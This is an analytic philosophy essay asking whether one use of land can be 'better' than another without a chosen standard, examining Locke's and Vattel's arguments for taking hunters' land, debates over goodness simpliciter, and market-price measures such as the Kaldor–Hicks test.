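# Whether "better use" of land or resources means anything apart from a chosen standard

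## How "better use" was measured when it justified taking land

A better-use argument is an argument that someone may take or keep a resource because they would use it better than its present holder. European writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries applied such arguments to land, above all in North America, where they pictured the inhabitants as hunters with more land than they needed. Ferguson and Veneziani (2020), in *Territorial rights and colonial wrongs*, trace these arguments through several founders of modern political and legal thought. One of the earliest is the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who held in 1625 that uncultivated land ought not to count as occupied, so foreigners might settle on it.

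The argument claims that a newcomer's use of the land is better than the holder's, then infers that the newcomer has a right to the land. Most people would reject that inference if a stranger offered to make better use of their garden. The comparison itself is harder to reject because it is unclear what kind of claim it is. "Better use" might describe a fact about the two uses themselves, or it might always mean "better by some standard", such as price, calories, welfare or cultural meaning. If it always depends on a standard, anyone who makes the comparison should explain why they chose that standard over another.

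### What Locke counted

The most influential version comes from the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise* of 1689. In the fifth chapter, Locke tries to explain how anyone can own a piece of an earth that God gave to everybody. He argues that people own their labour and that, by mixing it with something common, they make that thing theirs, provided they leave enough and as good for others and let nothing spoil. At this stage of the argument, the quality of the use hardly matters. The Indian who kills a deer owns it as securely as a farmer owns his wheat. Locke begins to compare uses when he turns to land and to the worry that whoever fences off a field has taken something from everyone else.

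He replies in §37 that the encloser gives more than he takes. He says an acre of enclosed and cultivated land yields ten times the provisions of an equally fertile acre lying in common, so a man who lives off ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred common ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. Locke then calls this ratio much too low and puts the true one nearer a hundred to one, which by the same method would raise the gift to 990 acres. He offers no harvest records for either figure. He asks whether a thousand acres of wild American woodland would supply its "needy and wretched inhabitants" as well as ten acres in Devonshire, and assumes the answer is no.

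Locke measures output per acre in this passage and compares land of equal fertility, but he is less careful about what counts as output. He begins with provisions that support human life and ends with "conveniencies", a much wider class. Measuring by the acre is also a choice. Output per acre matters most where land is short, and Locke insists that America has great tracts beyond what the inhabitants do or can use. For people in that position, food per day's work might be the more natural measure, but Locke never counts it.

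By §41 Locke has changed the measure from how much an acre yields to how well people live. Several American nations, he writes, are rich in land and poor in all the comforts of life. For want of labour they have less than a hundredth of the conveniences that the English enjoy, and the king of a large and fruitful territory there eats, sleeps and dresses worse than an English day-labourer. But higher yields don't necessarily make people live better. If a hundred times as much food feeds a hundred times as many people, nobody eats better, and if a landlord takes the surplus, the labourer may see little of it. Locke's comparison also covers only food, lodging and clothing. It leaves out the king's authority, his standing among his people and his freedom from an employer, so someone could accept the whole passage and still prefer the king's life.

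Locke also uses two other measures. In §40 he estimates that labour contributes nine tenths of the value of useful products, then raises the figure to ninety-nine hundredths after adding up the expenses of production. The crops he lists first, tobacco and sugar, are better suited to sale than to subsistence. In §42, in what he calls an aside, he says that a large population is worth more to a ruler than a large territory, and that a prince who protects honest industry will soon be too strong for his neighbours. By this measure, a use of land is good because it supports a large population and a powerful state.

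In §43, Locke then values the benefit of land in money. He compares an acre in England that bears twenty bushels of wheat with one in America that would bear the same under the same husbandry. He says the two have the same natural, intrinsic value. Yet he puts the English acre's yearly benefit to mankind at £5. If everything an Indian gained from the American acre in a year were "valued, and sold here", he thinks, it might fetch less than a penny. He adds that it would certainly come to less than a thousandth of the English figure. There were 240 pence in a pound, so a thousandth of £5 was just over a penny, and his two estimates are nearly the same.

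### What "sold here" does

Locke arrives at his figure of a penny for the American acre by imagining that everything an Indian got from it in a year was sold in England. Skins might have fetched something, but fresh venison would have rotted on the voyage. Much of what an acre can give the people who live on it, such as next season's game, a route to somewhere else, or a place that means something to them, could not be taken to an English market, and English buyers would have had no use for it anyway. Locke's method values all of this at zero, so the penny depends on English demand as well as on the land.

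Locke also supplies a case that runs the test in the other direction. In §48 he asks what a man would give for ten thousand or a hundred thousand acres of excellent land, already cultivated and stocked with cattle, in the middle of America, with no hope of trade with the rest of the world. He answers that it would not be worth enclosing, and that the man would let everything beyond his household's needs go back to the wild. Once the household was fed, the soil and husbandry that produce £5 a year in England would produce next to nothing in money there. The wheat would be just as nourishing, but it would have lost its price because there was no market for it.

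Locke's comparison is also odd because it prices the Indian's acre in money, which by his own theory the Indian never accepted. He holds that gold and silver have value only because people have agreed to value them. In §45 he says that great tracts of the earth still lie waste because their inhabitants have not joined the rest of mankind in consenting to the use of money.

Locke has a fair defence against the charge that he swaps measures to suit himself. In §37 he names a single standard, writing that before people began to want more than they needed, the value of things depended only on their "usefulness to the Life of Man". Provisions, comforts and pounds could all be evidence of that usefulness, with the £5 included for readers used to thinking in rents and prices. The widening ratios would not undermine this defence, since he presents the smaller ones as deliberate understatements. This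 is probably the best way to read him, but it requires price to track usefulness, and he denies that it always does. In §46 he says that gold, silver and diamonds owe their value more to fancy or agreement than to real use.

The vocabulary of the period made it easy to miss the shift from usefulness to profit. Ellen Meiksins Wood points out in *The Agrarian Origins of Capitalism* that "improve" came from the Old French for "into profit" and originally meant to do something for monetary gain, especially to cultivate land, rather than to make something better in general. An "improver" in Locke's century was someone who made land productive and profitable, often by enclosing waste. The word "waste" also implied a judgment. Locke notes in §42 that even in England people used it for any land without pasture, tillage or planting, and he thinks they were right to. Onur Ulas Ince (2011) observes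 in *Enclosing in God's Name, Accumulating for Mankind* that the contrast between value and waste becomes prominent in the chapter once Locke turns from acorns to land. From there on, improving land is both an efficient way to get food and a duty towards God, who meant the earth for use. A writer who calls one piece of land improved and another waste has applied a standard before comparing them.

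Scholars dispute whether Locke meant any of this to justify taking land. Barbara Arneil reads the treatise as a defence of English colonial policy, while Brian Smith argues in *One Body of People* (2018) that Locke did not treat wasteful use as a reason to take Native land.

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, in *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758), judged land use by a single measure, the number of people the earth can feed. He reasoned that if every nation had chosen to live by hunting, fishing and wild fruits, the globe could not support a tenth of its present inhabitants. He concluded that every nation has a natural obligation to cultivate its land. Vattel allowed that hunting and herding had been acceptable while people were few. But he argued that those who kept to this "idle mode of life" in a crowded world held more land than they would need if they worked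 it, and could not complain if more industrious and more cramped nations took part of it. By the same measure, he condemned the conquest of Peru and Mexico, which he classed as civilized empires.

### Three meanings of "standard-independent"

Locke and Vattel thought that farming was the better use of land whatever the hunters preferred, and that this was not just a matter of English or Swiss taste. Such a claim is meant to be independent of standards in some sense, but there are three such senses, and evidence for one may not support the others.

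Someone might claim that one use is better without stating or implying any standard. This standard-free claim would have to rely on what philosophers call goodness simpliciter, which means being good, full stop, rather than good as a kind of thing, for someone or for a purpose. Believers in goodness simpliciter are its natural defenders, while those who hold that nothing is better except by some standard think the claim is incomplete. Neither Locke nor Vattel needs it, since each says what land is for.

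Locke and Vattel rely on a standard they hold to be correct whatever anyone happens to value. For Locke it is usefulness to human life, and for Vattel it is feeding mankind. Both trace its authority to God or nature. Their claims about better use still depend entirely on that standard and are only as strong as the case for it, so anyone who doubts that God intended the earth to be farmed will want a different case. Two secular standards have since taken its place. Some people defend market price, arguing that it is neutral between the things different people want. Others defend welfare, arguing that food, money and comfort matter only so far as they make lives go better.

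The remaining possibility is dominance. One use dominates another if it is at least as good by every standard considered and better by at least one. If one use dominated another across all reasonable standards, nobody would have to settle which standard is right. This is the position people defend when they say that some uses are better by every standard. It is attractive because it requires few philosophical assumptions, but it is factually demanding, since a single reasonable standard that ranks the other use higher would refute it. Someone would also still have to decide which standards are reasonable.

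In Locke's account, the English acre does better on provisions, comfort, population and money, and he reports no measure on which it does worse. This doesn't establish that it was better used by every standard, because Locke chose the measures. All four are forms of material output or of the power that output buys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measures would be. He leaves out what a place means to the people who live there and the leisure that a way of life allows.

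### Incommensurable and incomparable

The reply that a farm and a hunting ground are too unlike to rank threatens both privileged standards and dominance. Ruth Chang shows in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that a reply of this kind can contain two claims, one much stronger than the other.

Two things are incommensurable if no common unit can measure how much better one is than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who finds oatmeal clearly better than cereal but cannot say how much better. The term comes from Greek geometry. A square's diagonal is plainly longer than its side, but the Pythagoreans had only whole numbers and their ratios, so they could not measure both lengths on one scale.

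Two things are incomparable if they cannot be ranked in a given respect. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and a career as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and they do not seem exactly equal either. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a true case of incomparability, but it illustrates the idea. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, but the terms differ. As Chang points out, incomparable things must be incommensurable, since without any ranking no unit can measure the gap between them. Incommensurable things, however, may still be comparable.

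The difference determines how much of Locke's argument the reply refutes. His ratios of ten, a hundred and a thousand to one need a common unit. If a critic shows that wheat and a hunting ground share no such unit, the ratios fail, but the farm could still be the better use, though not by any particular amount. To reject the ranking as well, the critic has to show that the two uses are incomparable, as the view that ways of life cannot be ranked requires. Even then, they would be incomparable only in some respect. The two pieces of ground are easy to compare in bushels per acre, so a defender of the farm can always appeal to that measure, and the dispute becomes whether it is the one that matters.

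## The view that nothing is better except by some standard

A defender of the farm could try to avoid the argument about measures by saying that farming is a better use of this valley than hunting and refusing to say in what way. Some philosophers think nobody can make such a standard-free claim, because a comparison without a standard is incomplete. Their case began with an observation about adjectives.

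### Red cars and good cars

Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), sorts adjectives by the inferences they allow. He calls "red" predicative because "this is a red book" splits into two claims, that it is a book and that it is red. "Big" is attributive, meaning that its sense depends on the noun it goes with. If "a big flea" meant something that is a flea and is also big, a big flea would be a big animal, since every flea is an animal.

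Geach argues that "good" is always attributive, using the example of a car in the distance. One person can see that the object is red but not what it is, while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Between them they know that it is a red car. But nobody could find out that something is a good car by combining one person's report that it is good with another's report that it is a car. Geach concludes that nothing is just good or bad, only a good or bad thing of some kind, so when someone says "that's good", the listener has to supply the noun.

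Judith Jarvis Thomson made the test more general in *Normativity* (2008), which Almotahari and Hosein (2014) quote at length in *Is anything just plain good?*. If an adjective is predicative, it still applies when we describe the same thing as another kind of thing. An acidic drink that is also a liquid, for example, is an acidic liquid. But a good tennis player who also plays chess may be a terrible chess player, so "good" fails the test. Thomson also loosened Geach's view by pointing out that something can be good for Alfred without being a good anything, as Byrne (2016) notes in *Might anything be plain good?*. In her view, things are always good in some way, such as for a person or for a purpose, and the words that complete "good" need not be a noun.

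The noun in the sentence about the valley, "use", does little to supply a standard. Geach thinks that anyone who knows what a hygrometer is for knows roughly what a good one would be, whereas "event" and "thing" are too empty to supply any standard. He says it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, though it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. "Use" falls somewhere between "hygrometer" and "event", because every use has a purpose, so hunting can go well or badly as hunting, and farming as farming. But the hunter and the farmer have different purposes, and the word "use" doesn't determine which of these the valley ought to serve. Nobody made the valley for a purpose, unless God did, as Locke believed. On Geach's view, the speaker has to make the noun more specific, perhaps as "use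 of the valley for growing food". On Thomson's view, the speaker could also say whom farming would be better for.

### Better in what respect

This argument has a gap, because the test is about "good" and the disputed sentence contains "better". Comparatives can behave differently. A big flea is not a big animal, but the bigger of two fleas is also the bigger of two animals. Almotahari and Hosein mention a theory of adjectives that explains why. For words like "expensive" and "good", context supplies both a dimension and a threshold along it. A comparison removes the threshold, since the bigger flea need not be big, but keeps the dimension. People seldom have to ask about the dimension of "bigger", which is always some kind of size, but the dimension of "better" varies widely. For example, the better of two tennis players may be the worse of two chess players.

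Ruth Chang argues directly that comparisons need a dimension, without relying on how "good" combines with nouns. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incomparability, she says that "better than" is a three-place relation, "x is better than y with respect to V". She calls V the covering value. It can be any consideration that allows a meaningful evaluative comparison, as general as moral goodness or as particular as how much something would please her grandmother. In her example, philosophy may be better than pushpin, an old children's game, for gaining a kind of understanding, but worse for relaxation or hand-eye coordination. Nobody can fully understand the claim that philosophy is better until someone says which of these is meant or the conversation makes it obvious. The same holds outside ethics. Chang observes elsewhere that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball except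 in some respect, such as length or mass.

On her view, the sentence about the valley is incomplete rather than false. It is probably true of most valleys with decent soil if we add "in calories per acre", but it may well be false if we add "in the free time it leaves people" or "as a way of keeping up the hunters' ties to their ancestors".

Stephen Finlay goes further and builds the standard into the meaning of "good". In *Confusion of Tongues* (2014) he argues that to call something good is to say that it makes some end, supplied by the context, more likely. One option is better than another, relative to an end, if it makes that end more likely than the other does. Farming is probably the better use of the valley if the end is to feed a growing town, but it is not if the end is for the hunters' grandchildren to live as hunters. Settlers talking among themselves share an end and needn't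 mention it. Finlay thinks people also leave the end out when their listeners don't share it, because the omission puts pressure on the listeners to adopt it. A settler who tells the hunters that farming is simply the better use would be applying this pressure.

Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *In defence of good simpliciter*, points out that Finlay's reasons for treating "good" as relative to an end apply equally to "ought", "reason" and "wrong". So a critic who uses Finlay's theory against the settlers must also accept that taking the hunters' land was wrong only relative to some end, which many critics of the settlers would not want to say. Chang's claim avoids this problem because it is only about comparisons, not about whether the taking was wrong.

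### Whether grammar can settle the matter

Most believers in goodness simpliciter accept what Geach says about cars. They deny that it shows anything about whether some things are good, full stop, because a word can have two uses. For example, someone can be a famous philatelist without being famous, full stop, but Muhammad Ali was simply famous. Charles Pigden makes a similar case for "bad" in *Geach on 'Good'*. A nuclear missile can be an excellent missile, and people who call it evil do not mean that it works badly. Geach might answer that they mean it is a bad artefact. Pigden replies that either "artefact", like "event", is too empty to supply a standard, or the standard for artefacts is efficiency, in which case the missile is a good one.

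Pigden's own definition, however, supports a defender of the farm less than it first appears to. He says that something is good, in the plain use, if it does well enough at being or doing what is required, and the context usually settles whose requirements apply. When financiers call a counter-revolution a good thing, they mean that it meets their requirements, which are a standard. The exception is the goodness that G. E. Moore described in *Principia Ethica* (1903), a simple, indefinable property that right actions bring about as much of as possible. Pigden thinks this idea makes sense, but he also thinks that nothing is good in Moore's sense. He is an error theorist, someone who holds that moral claims are mostly false because they refer to properties that do not exist. He therefore defends "farming is just better" as meaningful but gives no reason to believe it.

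Thomson replied that people know what it is to be simply famous, namely to be well known, and asked what it would be to be simply good. Almotahari and Hosein share her conclusion but don't think this reply will persuade anyone. Moore said from the start that goodness has no analysis, and nobody gives up the word "truth" for lack of one. Miles Tucker, in *Simply Good*, adds that Thomson first claimed that there is no property of being simply good because "good" has no such use, and now claims that "good" has no such use because there is no such property.

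Richard Arneson doubts that the English word "good" matters. In a passage that Almotahari and Hosein quote, he argues that even if no language on earth could have expressed Moore's idea in 1903, Moore could have invented the concepts he needed, as Einstein did. If "good" can't express the idea, a philosopher can introduce a new word, "good*". Almotahari and Hosein list Nicholas Sturgeon among the other critics who think the grammatical point does not refute Moore's kind of theory.

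They try to repair Geach's argument so that it meets these objections, and they do not assume that "good" is always attributive. They say that if there is a property of being simply good, people can think about it, and so can express it with a sentence like "pleasure is good". If "good" can express the property there, it should also be able to express it in front of a noun, as "famous" can. In their example, Roger Federer plays amateur chess, and someone points at him and calls him a famous chess player, then adds that he isn't famous for his chess. That makes sense. But calling Torquemada, the Spanish inquisitor, a good chess player and adding that he wasn't good as a chess player sounds like a contradiction. They conclude that "good" in front of a noun never expresses plain goodness, and therefore that there is no such property. A new word would then have nothing to refer to. They also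 find it odd that anyone should need one, because goodness is supposed to be something that ordinary people notice and act on every day, unlike the Higgs boson, which nobody had reason to name before particle physics.

Byrne disputes the step from "pleasure is good" to "good" in front of a noun, using "flat" as a counterexample. A flat road is flat for a road, but the same surface would make a bad snooker table. In front of a noun, "flat" always depends on the noun in this way. On its own, though, it can mean having no bumps at all, as when a geometer says that a plane is flat. So an adjective can have a plain use by itself and lose it in front of a noun. Byrne concedes that "good" is not the same sort of adjective as "flat", and that Almotahari and Hosein could revise their premise to exempt words like "flat". But he sees no reason to accept the revised premise except to save the argument.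 He concludes that philosophers would need other grounds to reject plain goodness.

Byrne seems to be right about this, and the argument from grammar does not rule out goodness simpliciter. But his example is little use to someone who wants a comparison with no standard. "Flat" can stand alone because bumpiness is a scale that ends at a surface with no bumps. Calling one surface flatter than another still compares how bumpy they are, just as calling one person more famous than another compares how widely they are known. Both words can be used without a comparison class, such as roads or chess players, but "flatter" and "more famous" still compare things in a particular respect.

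Cosker-Rowland argues for goodness simpliciter in a different way, starting from what people disagree about. Some people think democracy is valuable apart from anything it does for individuals, and others deny it. Retributivists think it is good to punish someone for a terrible crime even if the punishment deters and reforms nobody. These would not be real disagreements if goodness simpliciter made no sense. Someone who says it is good that the Nazis lost the war also seems to mean more than that it was good for a lot of people. These examples support a reasonable presumption in favour of the idea. A defender of the farm might try to add cultivating the earth as another example of something good simpliciter.

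But Cosker-Rowland also has to answer Thomson's complaint that nobody has even a rough grasp of what it takes to be good simpliciter, and does so by listing standards. Some philosophers say the things that are good simpliciter are those that produce more than average pleasure. Others say they are the things that everyone with full information would desire for their own sake, or that there is sufficient reason to desire, admire or promote. People disagree about these proposals, but they disagree as much about what makes a good person or a good film. This is a fair answer to Thomson, but it also means that anyone who adopts one of the proposals and applies it to the valley is ranking farming and hunting by a standard that they believe is the correct one.

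### Intrinsic goodness as a respect

Moore's defenders can accept this. Tucker argues that Thomson attacked the wrong idea, a generic goodness shared by everything that is good in any way. He agrees that this idea is hopeless, because nothing could fail to have generic goodness. Something that was not good in any way would still be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some way. The same reasoning rules out one reading of the sentence about the valley, on which "better" only means better in some respect or other. On that reading, farming and hunting would each be better than the other.

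Tucker says that Moore cared about intrinsic goodness, which depends only on what a thing is like in itself, so the thing would still have it if nothing else existed. Tucker grants that this is one way of being good among several, but denies that it is relative to a person, a purpose or a kind of thing. Chang can accept both points, because a covering value does not have to be anyone's purpose, and she counts intrinsic values among the possible covering values. So a follower of Moore can complete the disputed sentence by saying that farming this valley would have better results than hunting in it, with respect to intrinsic goodness.

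Another way to complete the claim is to say that a world in which people farm the valley is a better state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* describes views that explain goodness simpliciter as the goodness of states of affairs. Almotahari and Hosein object that being a state of affairs, unlike being a toaster, sets no standard to meet. They compare asking which states of affairs are better as states of affairs to asking which objects are most famous as objects, a question nobody could begin to answer. Tucker agrees, so he uses intrinsic goodness itself as the respect in which one thing is better than another.

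Only Chang's part of the case against standard-free claims therefore survives. Nobody has shown that goodness simpliciter is nonsense, but when its defenders explain how one thing could have more of it than another, they name something to compare the two by. A follower of Moore might object that this changes only the wording, since by "just better" they always meant having more intrinsic goodness. That is partly fair, but naming intrinsic goodness makes a practical difference in an argument over land. Using a valley is mostly a means to other things, and on Moore's theory a means is as good as what it brings about. Someone who prefers the farm on these grounds has to say what farming brings about that is good in itself, and how much of it hunting would bring about instead. Moore thought the greatest goods were affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty, and it isn't obvious that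 farmers have more of either than hunters do.

### What needing a standard leaves open

Geach denied that "better only by some standard" implies "better only in someone's opinion", though people sometimes take it that way. Once it is clear what an A is, he says, whether something is a good A does not depend on people's tastes. He was arguing partly against philosophers at Oxford who thought that calling something good was mainly a way of recommending it. He replied that someone who understood cricket but did not care about it could explain what makes a good wicket to bat on, and that calling someone a good burglar is no compliment.

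The same is true of land. If the standard is calories per acre, anyone can rank the uses by weighing the harvest and the game and measuring the ground, and Locke's ratio of ten to one could be wrong even if every reader in England believed it. On Finlay's theory, too, whether farming makes a given end more likely is a matter of fact. Opinion may affect which standard someone chooses, but it doesn't determine whether the ranking by that standard is true.

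Every comparison needs some standard, but not every standard is appropriate. Chang describes a judge choosing between two pianists, Anastice and Beatrice, in a competition meant to reward musical talent. The judge could rank them by looks, or by whether they played the judge's favourite Chopin, but Beatrice would be right to protest if she lost on those grounds. Similarly, uses of a valley could be ranked by how much they would please someone's grandmother, but nobody would accept that ranking as a reason to move the inhabitants. Chang also leaves room for the view that one value is privileged, so that "simply better" is short for "better by that value". Anyone who holds this view has to name the value and defend it.

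Everyone who enters the competition knows what the prize is for, but settlers and hunters disagree about what the valley is for. If the settlers say that food is a better standard than attachment to a place, the hunters can ask in what respect it is better, and the argument starts again, this time about how to rank standards. The settlers might try to end it by giving reasons for their standard, such as that people die without food, instead of ranking it against the alternatives. Or they might say that both standards are parts of something wider that determines how much each counts.

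### All things considered

Many judgments have the form "this is better in one way, that is better in another, but all things considered this is better". Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, asks what gives each consideration its proper weight. She answers that there is usually a more comprehensive value that has the considerations as parts, and that "all things considered" is a placeholder for it. This is plainly so in some cases, as when a department hiring a philosopher finds one candidate more original and another clearer, and then judges the first better all things considered. Here the comprehensive value is philosophical talent, which determines how much originality counts against clarity.

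Chang argues that a comprehensive value also fixes the weights when the considerations are much further apart, as when someone weighs an enjoyable walk in the park against doing their taxes. The comprehensive value in such cases often has no name. Chang doesn't find that suspicious, since people recognized sexual harassment and complained about it before they had the term. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* she applies the idea to conflicts between what is moral and what is good for oneself. Her main argument is that if a comprehensive value fixes the weights in the hiring case, her opponents must explain why none does in the tax case.

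She allows two exceptions. First, people can stipulate weights, as someone might decide that the ideal evening is one part Kant to two parts television comedy. "All things considered" then stands only for that stipulation. Second, if one option dominates another, it is better all things considered without any weighing, so the claim that it is better does not depend on a comprehensive value.

James Okapal, in *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*, objects that Chang has not shown that comprehensive values are needed. She holds that a theory of rational choice must appeal to something beyond the values at stake and the circumstances. She argues in part that even God could not say, apart from any circumstances, whether one job candidate's technical skill counts for more than another's relaxed teaching style, because there is no fact about it. Okapal replies that this assumes what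 she needs to prove. Someone who believes torture is always unacceptable thinks at least one consideration has a fixed weight in all circumstances. He adds that if Chang's requirements are only questions a theory should answer, almost any theory can answer them, including one whose only rule is to choose something, no matter what.

Chang also says a comprehensive value explains how people can agree about what matters in a choice and still disagree about how much each thing matters. Okapal thinks an ordinary rule can explain that too. He imagines two friends with identical wine cellars going to the same dinner, where the host is serving a Hungarian chicken dish. Both follow the rule that a wine suitable for the food beats a better wine, unless the better wine is very much better. One brings a reliable Chablis and the other a Hungarian white of uncertain quality. They agree on the rule but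 disagree about how it applies, because "suitable" and "very much better" are imprecise.

Okapal's objection weakens the case for nameless values, because a rule, or a judgment that balances several rules, might serve the same purpose. It is less help to someone who wants to say that farming is better all things considered without giving a standard. The friends' rule for choosing wine is also a standard, in the sense of something people rank options by. Whether Chang or Okapal is right, the ranking of the two uses depends on something that determines how much food counts against leisure or attachment to a place.

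A nameless value is also hard for others to check. If the settlers say that farming is better all things considered, but can neither name the value nor state a rule, the hunters cannot tell whether a comprehensive value lies behind the claim or only weights the settlers picked to favour farming. One way to test this is to apply the same weights to another case. If extra food outweighed the hunters' attachment to the valley, it should also outweigh the settlers' attachment to their farms when a stranger arrives who can grow twice as much. If the settlers reject that result, they must either change the weights or identify a relevant difference between the hunters' attachment and their own.

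## The view that market price is a neutral standard

Market price seems to settle how much food should count against attachment to a place without anyone choosing the weights. At an auction for a field, one bidder may want to grow wheat, another to build houses and a third to keep the field as a meadow. They all bid in the same money, and the auctioneer doesn't ask what they want the field for. A farmer who buys timber for fences also has to outbid people who want it for ships or firewood, so the price he pays depends on how much they want it. If his harvest sells for more than the land, timber and labour cost him, its buyers paid more for it than anyone else would have paid for those inputs.

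Nobody in this example had to decide that bread matters more than ships or meadows, and a pacifist pays the same for steel as a gunmaker. Defenders of price therefore see it as a way of combining everybody's standards, such as food, comfort or cultural meaning, rather than as a rival to them. On their view, each person's standard counts for as much as that person will give up for it.

### Mises and Neurath on choosing without prices

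The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, went further and argued that in a complex economy nobody can choose rationally between uses of resources without prices. He allowed that people can judge directly whether they want more wine or more oil, but saw a difficulty with what he called goods of a higher order, the materials, machines and land that people use to make other things. Suppose a government has to choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. Both schemes take years and use up many intermediate products that could have gone into something else. An engineer can list the steel and cement that each scheme needs, but nobody can tell from the list which scheme would make people give up more of what they want elsewhere.

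Mises thought that prices let people compare different uses of resources. Prices draw on the valuations of everyone who trades, and they reduce unlike goods to one unit. They also give each producer a check on his plans, because if he cannot cover his costs, he learns that others "understand how to make a better use" of his materials. In *The Creation of Knowledge in Society*, Art Carden applies similar reasoning to Locke's rule against waste. He argues that property and exchange allow people to define waste in the first place, by informing owners about the other uses their resources could have.

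Mises's example of a choice that needs no prices makes his argument hard to apply to the hunters' valley. He says a farmer living in isolation could easily compare extending his pasture with hunting more, because both activities are short and he can see what each requires and yields. Hunters and settlers can also see what farming and hunting involve, so they don't face the difficulty that makes the dam and the mine hard to compare. Their problem is that they have two sets of wants and would need some way to combine them, whereas Mises was thinking of one person with one set of wants.

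Mises also thought that price leaves some things out. Someone calculating whether a waterworks will be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through the loss of tourists. Yet that beauty might be reason enough not to build it. Mises considered such reasons fully rational and said that people should weigh them directly, since they know how highly they value beauty, health and honour. He denied that money is a yardstick of value and ridiculed attempts to put a price on the human losses of emigration and war. It is hard to see how he could have accepted Locke's valuation of an American acre at a penny.

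The essay grew out of a 1919 lecture in which Mises responded to a book by Otto Neurath, according to Wikipedia's article on the essay. Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, wanted a planned economy without money. He replied to Mises in the 1920s that people can compare uses in kind, by their actual effects. Planners would draw up several complete plans and list the food, housing, leisure and illness each would bring, and people would choose among the plans as wholes.

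One of Neurath's examples was a country that can save coal by making people work harder. Whether it should do so depends partly on technical guesses, such as how far water power and solar heat will replace coal, and partly on how much people now alive care whether later generations freeze. Neurath saw no common unit for adding these things up. Prices help little because people not yet born cannot bid. In Chang's terms, Neurath thought the options were incommensurable but still comparable.

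Mises had already answered in the original essay that calculation in kind works for consumption goods but "completely fails" for goods of a higher order. Hoff (1949), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Society*, reports that the sociologist Max Weber independently reached a similar conclusion. This is a serious objection to running a whole economy in Neurath's way. Before people can choose between his lists, someone has to find out what each plan would produce and whether another plan could produce the same with less, which is hard to do without prices or something very like them. But the objection doesn't apply to the final choice between lists, and Mises treats the waterfall much as Neurath treats the coal.

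The settlers can treat the valley as one input among many and use its price to decide whether to grow their wheat there or elsewhere. For the hunters, the valley is more like the waterfall. Someone who ranks the two uses by price alone has therefore already adopted the settlers' view of what kind of thing the valley is.

### Best use when nobody is selling

Property appraisers value land at its "highest and best use". This is the use that gives the land its highest value among those that are legally permissible, physically possible and financially feasible. The standard suits a bank that wants to know what a plot would sell for if the borrower stopped paying, but it is much less suited to arguing that one use is better than another, because the result depends on current law. If a government reserves a valley for hunting, farming there fails the legal test. If the government repeals that law,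 farming may become the best use overnight, though the soil and the game have not changed.

Market value also leaves out what a home is worth to the person who already lives there. It is roughly what a typical informed buyer would pay, so a house that one family has occupied for a century has the same market value as an identical house whose owners arrived last year. Appraisers have no reason to ask what the family would want in exchange for leaving.

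Governments often have to choose between uses of land when there is no sale to observe. Economists agree that a change is an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses, but hardly any change in land use meets that condition. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, now called the Kaldor–Hicks test. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Suppose farmers would pay 5 million to have a marsh drained, and the people who fish there would accept 3 million for the loss. Draining the marsh passes, because a payment of 4 million would leave both groups better off. The test doesn't require the farmers to make the payment. Kaldor regarded whether they should as a separate political question, and hoped that economists could judge efficiency without taking sides on who deserves what.

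In the 1970s Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a judge, turned this kind of test into a general standard for law. He argued that legal rules should maximise a society's wealth. He defined wealth as the total value of everything in the society, measured by what people would pay for things they don't own and what they would demand to give up things they do. Posner presented this as an alternative to maximising happiness, and he accepted that a desire counts only to the extent that someone can back it with money.

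### One valley and four prices

Posner's definition uses two kinds of price, a buyer's and an owner's. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to get something, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. For a bag of nails the two are nearly equal. For a homeland they may be very far apart, as in this invented case:

| | Hunters | Settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the valley | 1 million | 5 million |
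| Would accept to give it up | 20 million | 6 million |

If the hunters hold title to the valley, the settlers will offer at most 5 million to buy them out. The hunters want 20 million, so there is no sale and hunting stays. Hunting is also the efficient use by the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the winners from a forced change to farming could not compensate the losers. If the settlers hold title, the hunters can offer only 1 million for land that the settlers won't sell for less than 6 million, so farming stays and is the efficient use. The two peoples' wants and the valley's soil are the same in both cases. The only difference is who owns the valley, which the better-use argument was supposed to decide.

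This can happen even if the hunters aren't confused. If they have savings of 1 million, they cannot pay more than that for the valley, however much they love it. But if they hold title to the valley, which others would buy for 5 million, their savings don't limit the price they can ask.

A defender of price might start by assuming that neither group has title. A government could then auction the valley, and the settlers would win by 5 million to 1 million. It could instead give both groups a claim to the valley and ask how much each would want to give it up. The hunters would name 20 million and the settlers 6 million. The settlers would cost less to compensate, so the hunters would stay. Both procedures treat the groups alike, and the four prices are no basis for choosing between them. Someone has to decide whether people should have to buy the place they live in or whether others should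 have to buy them out.

This problem is similar to, but distinct from, a better-known one that the economist Tibor Scitovsky published in 1941. Scitovsky showed that a change can pass the Kaldor–Hicks test and that reversing it can then pass too. Suppose that under hunting, a hunter gets two deer and a farmer gets one sack of wheat, while under farming, the hunter gets one deer and the farmer gets two sacks. Each would much rather have one deer and one sack than two of either. Moving from hunting to farming gives the farmer an extra sack. He could give most of it to the hunter, who would prefer one deer and some wheat to his old two deer, and both would gain. Moving from farming to hunting gives the hunter an extra deer. He could give most of it to the farmer, and both would again gain, so each use is better than the other by the test.

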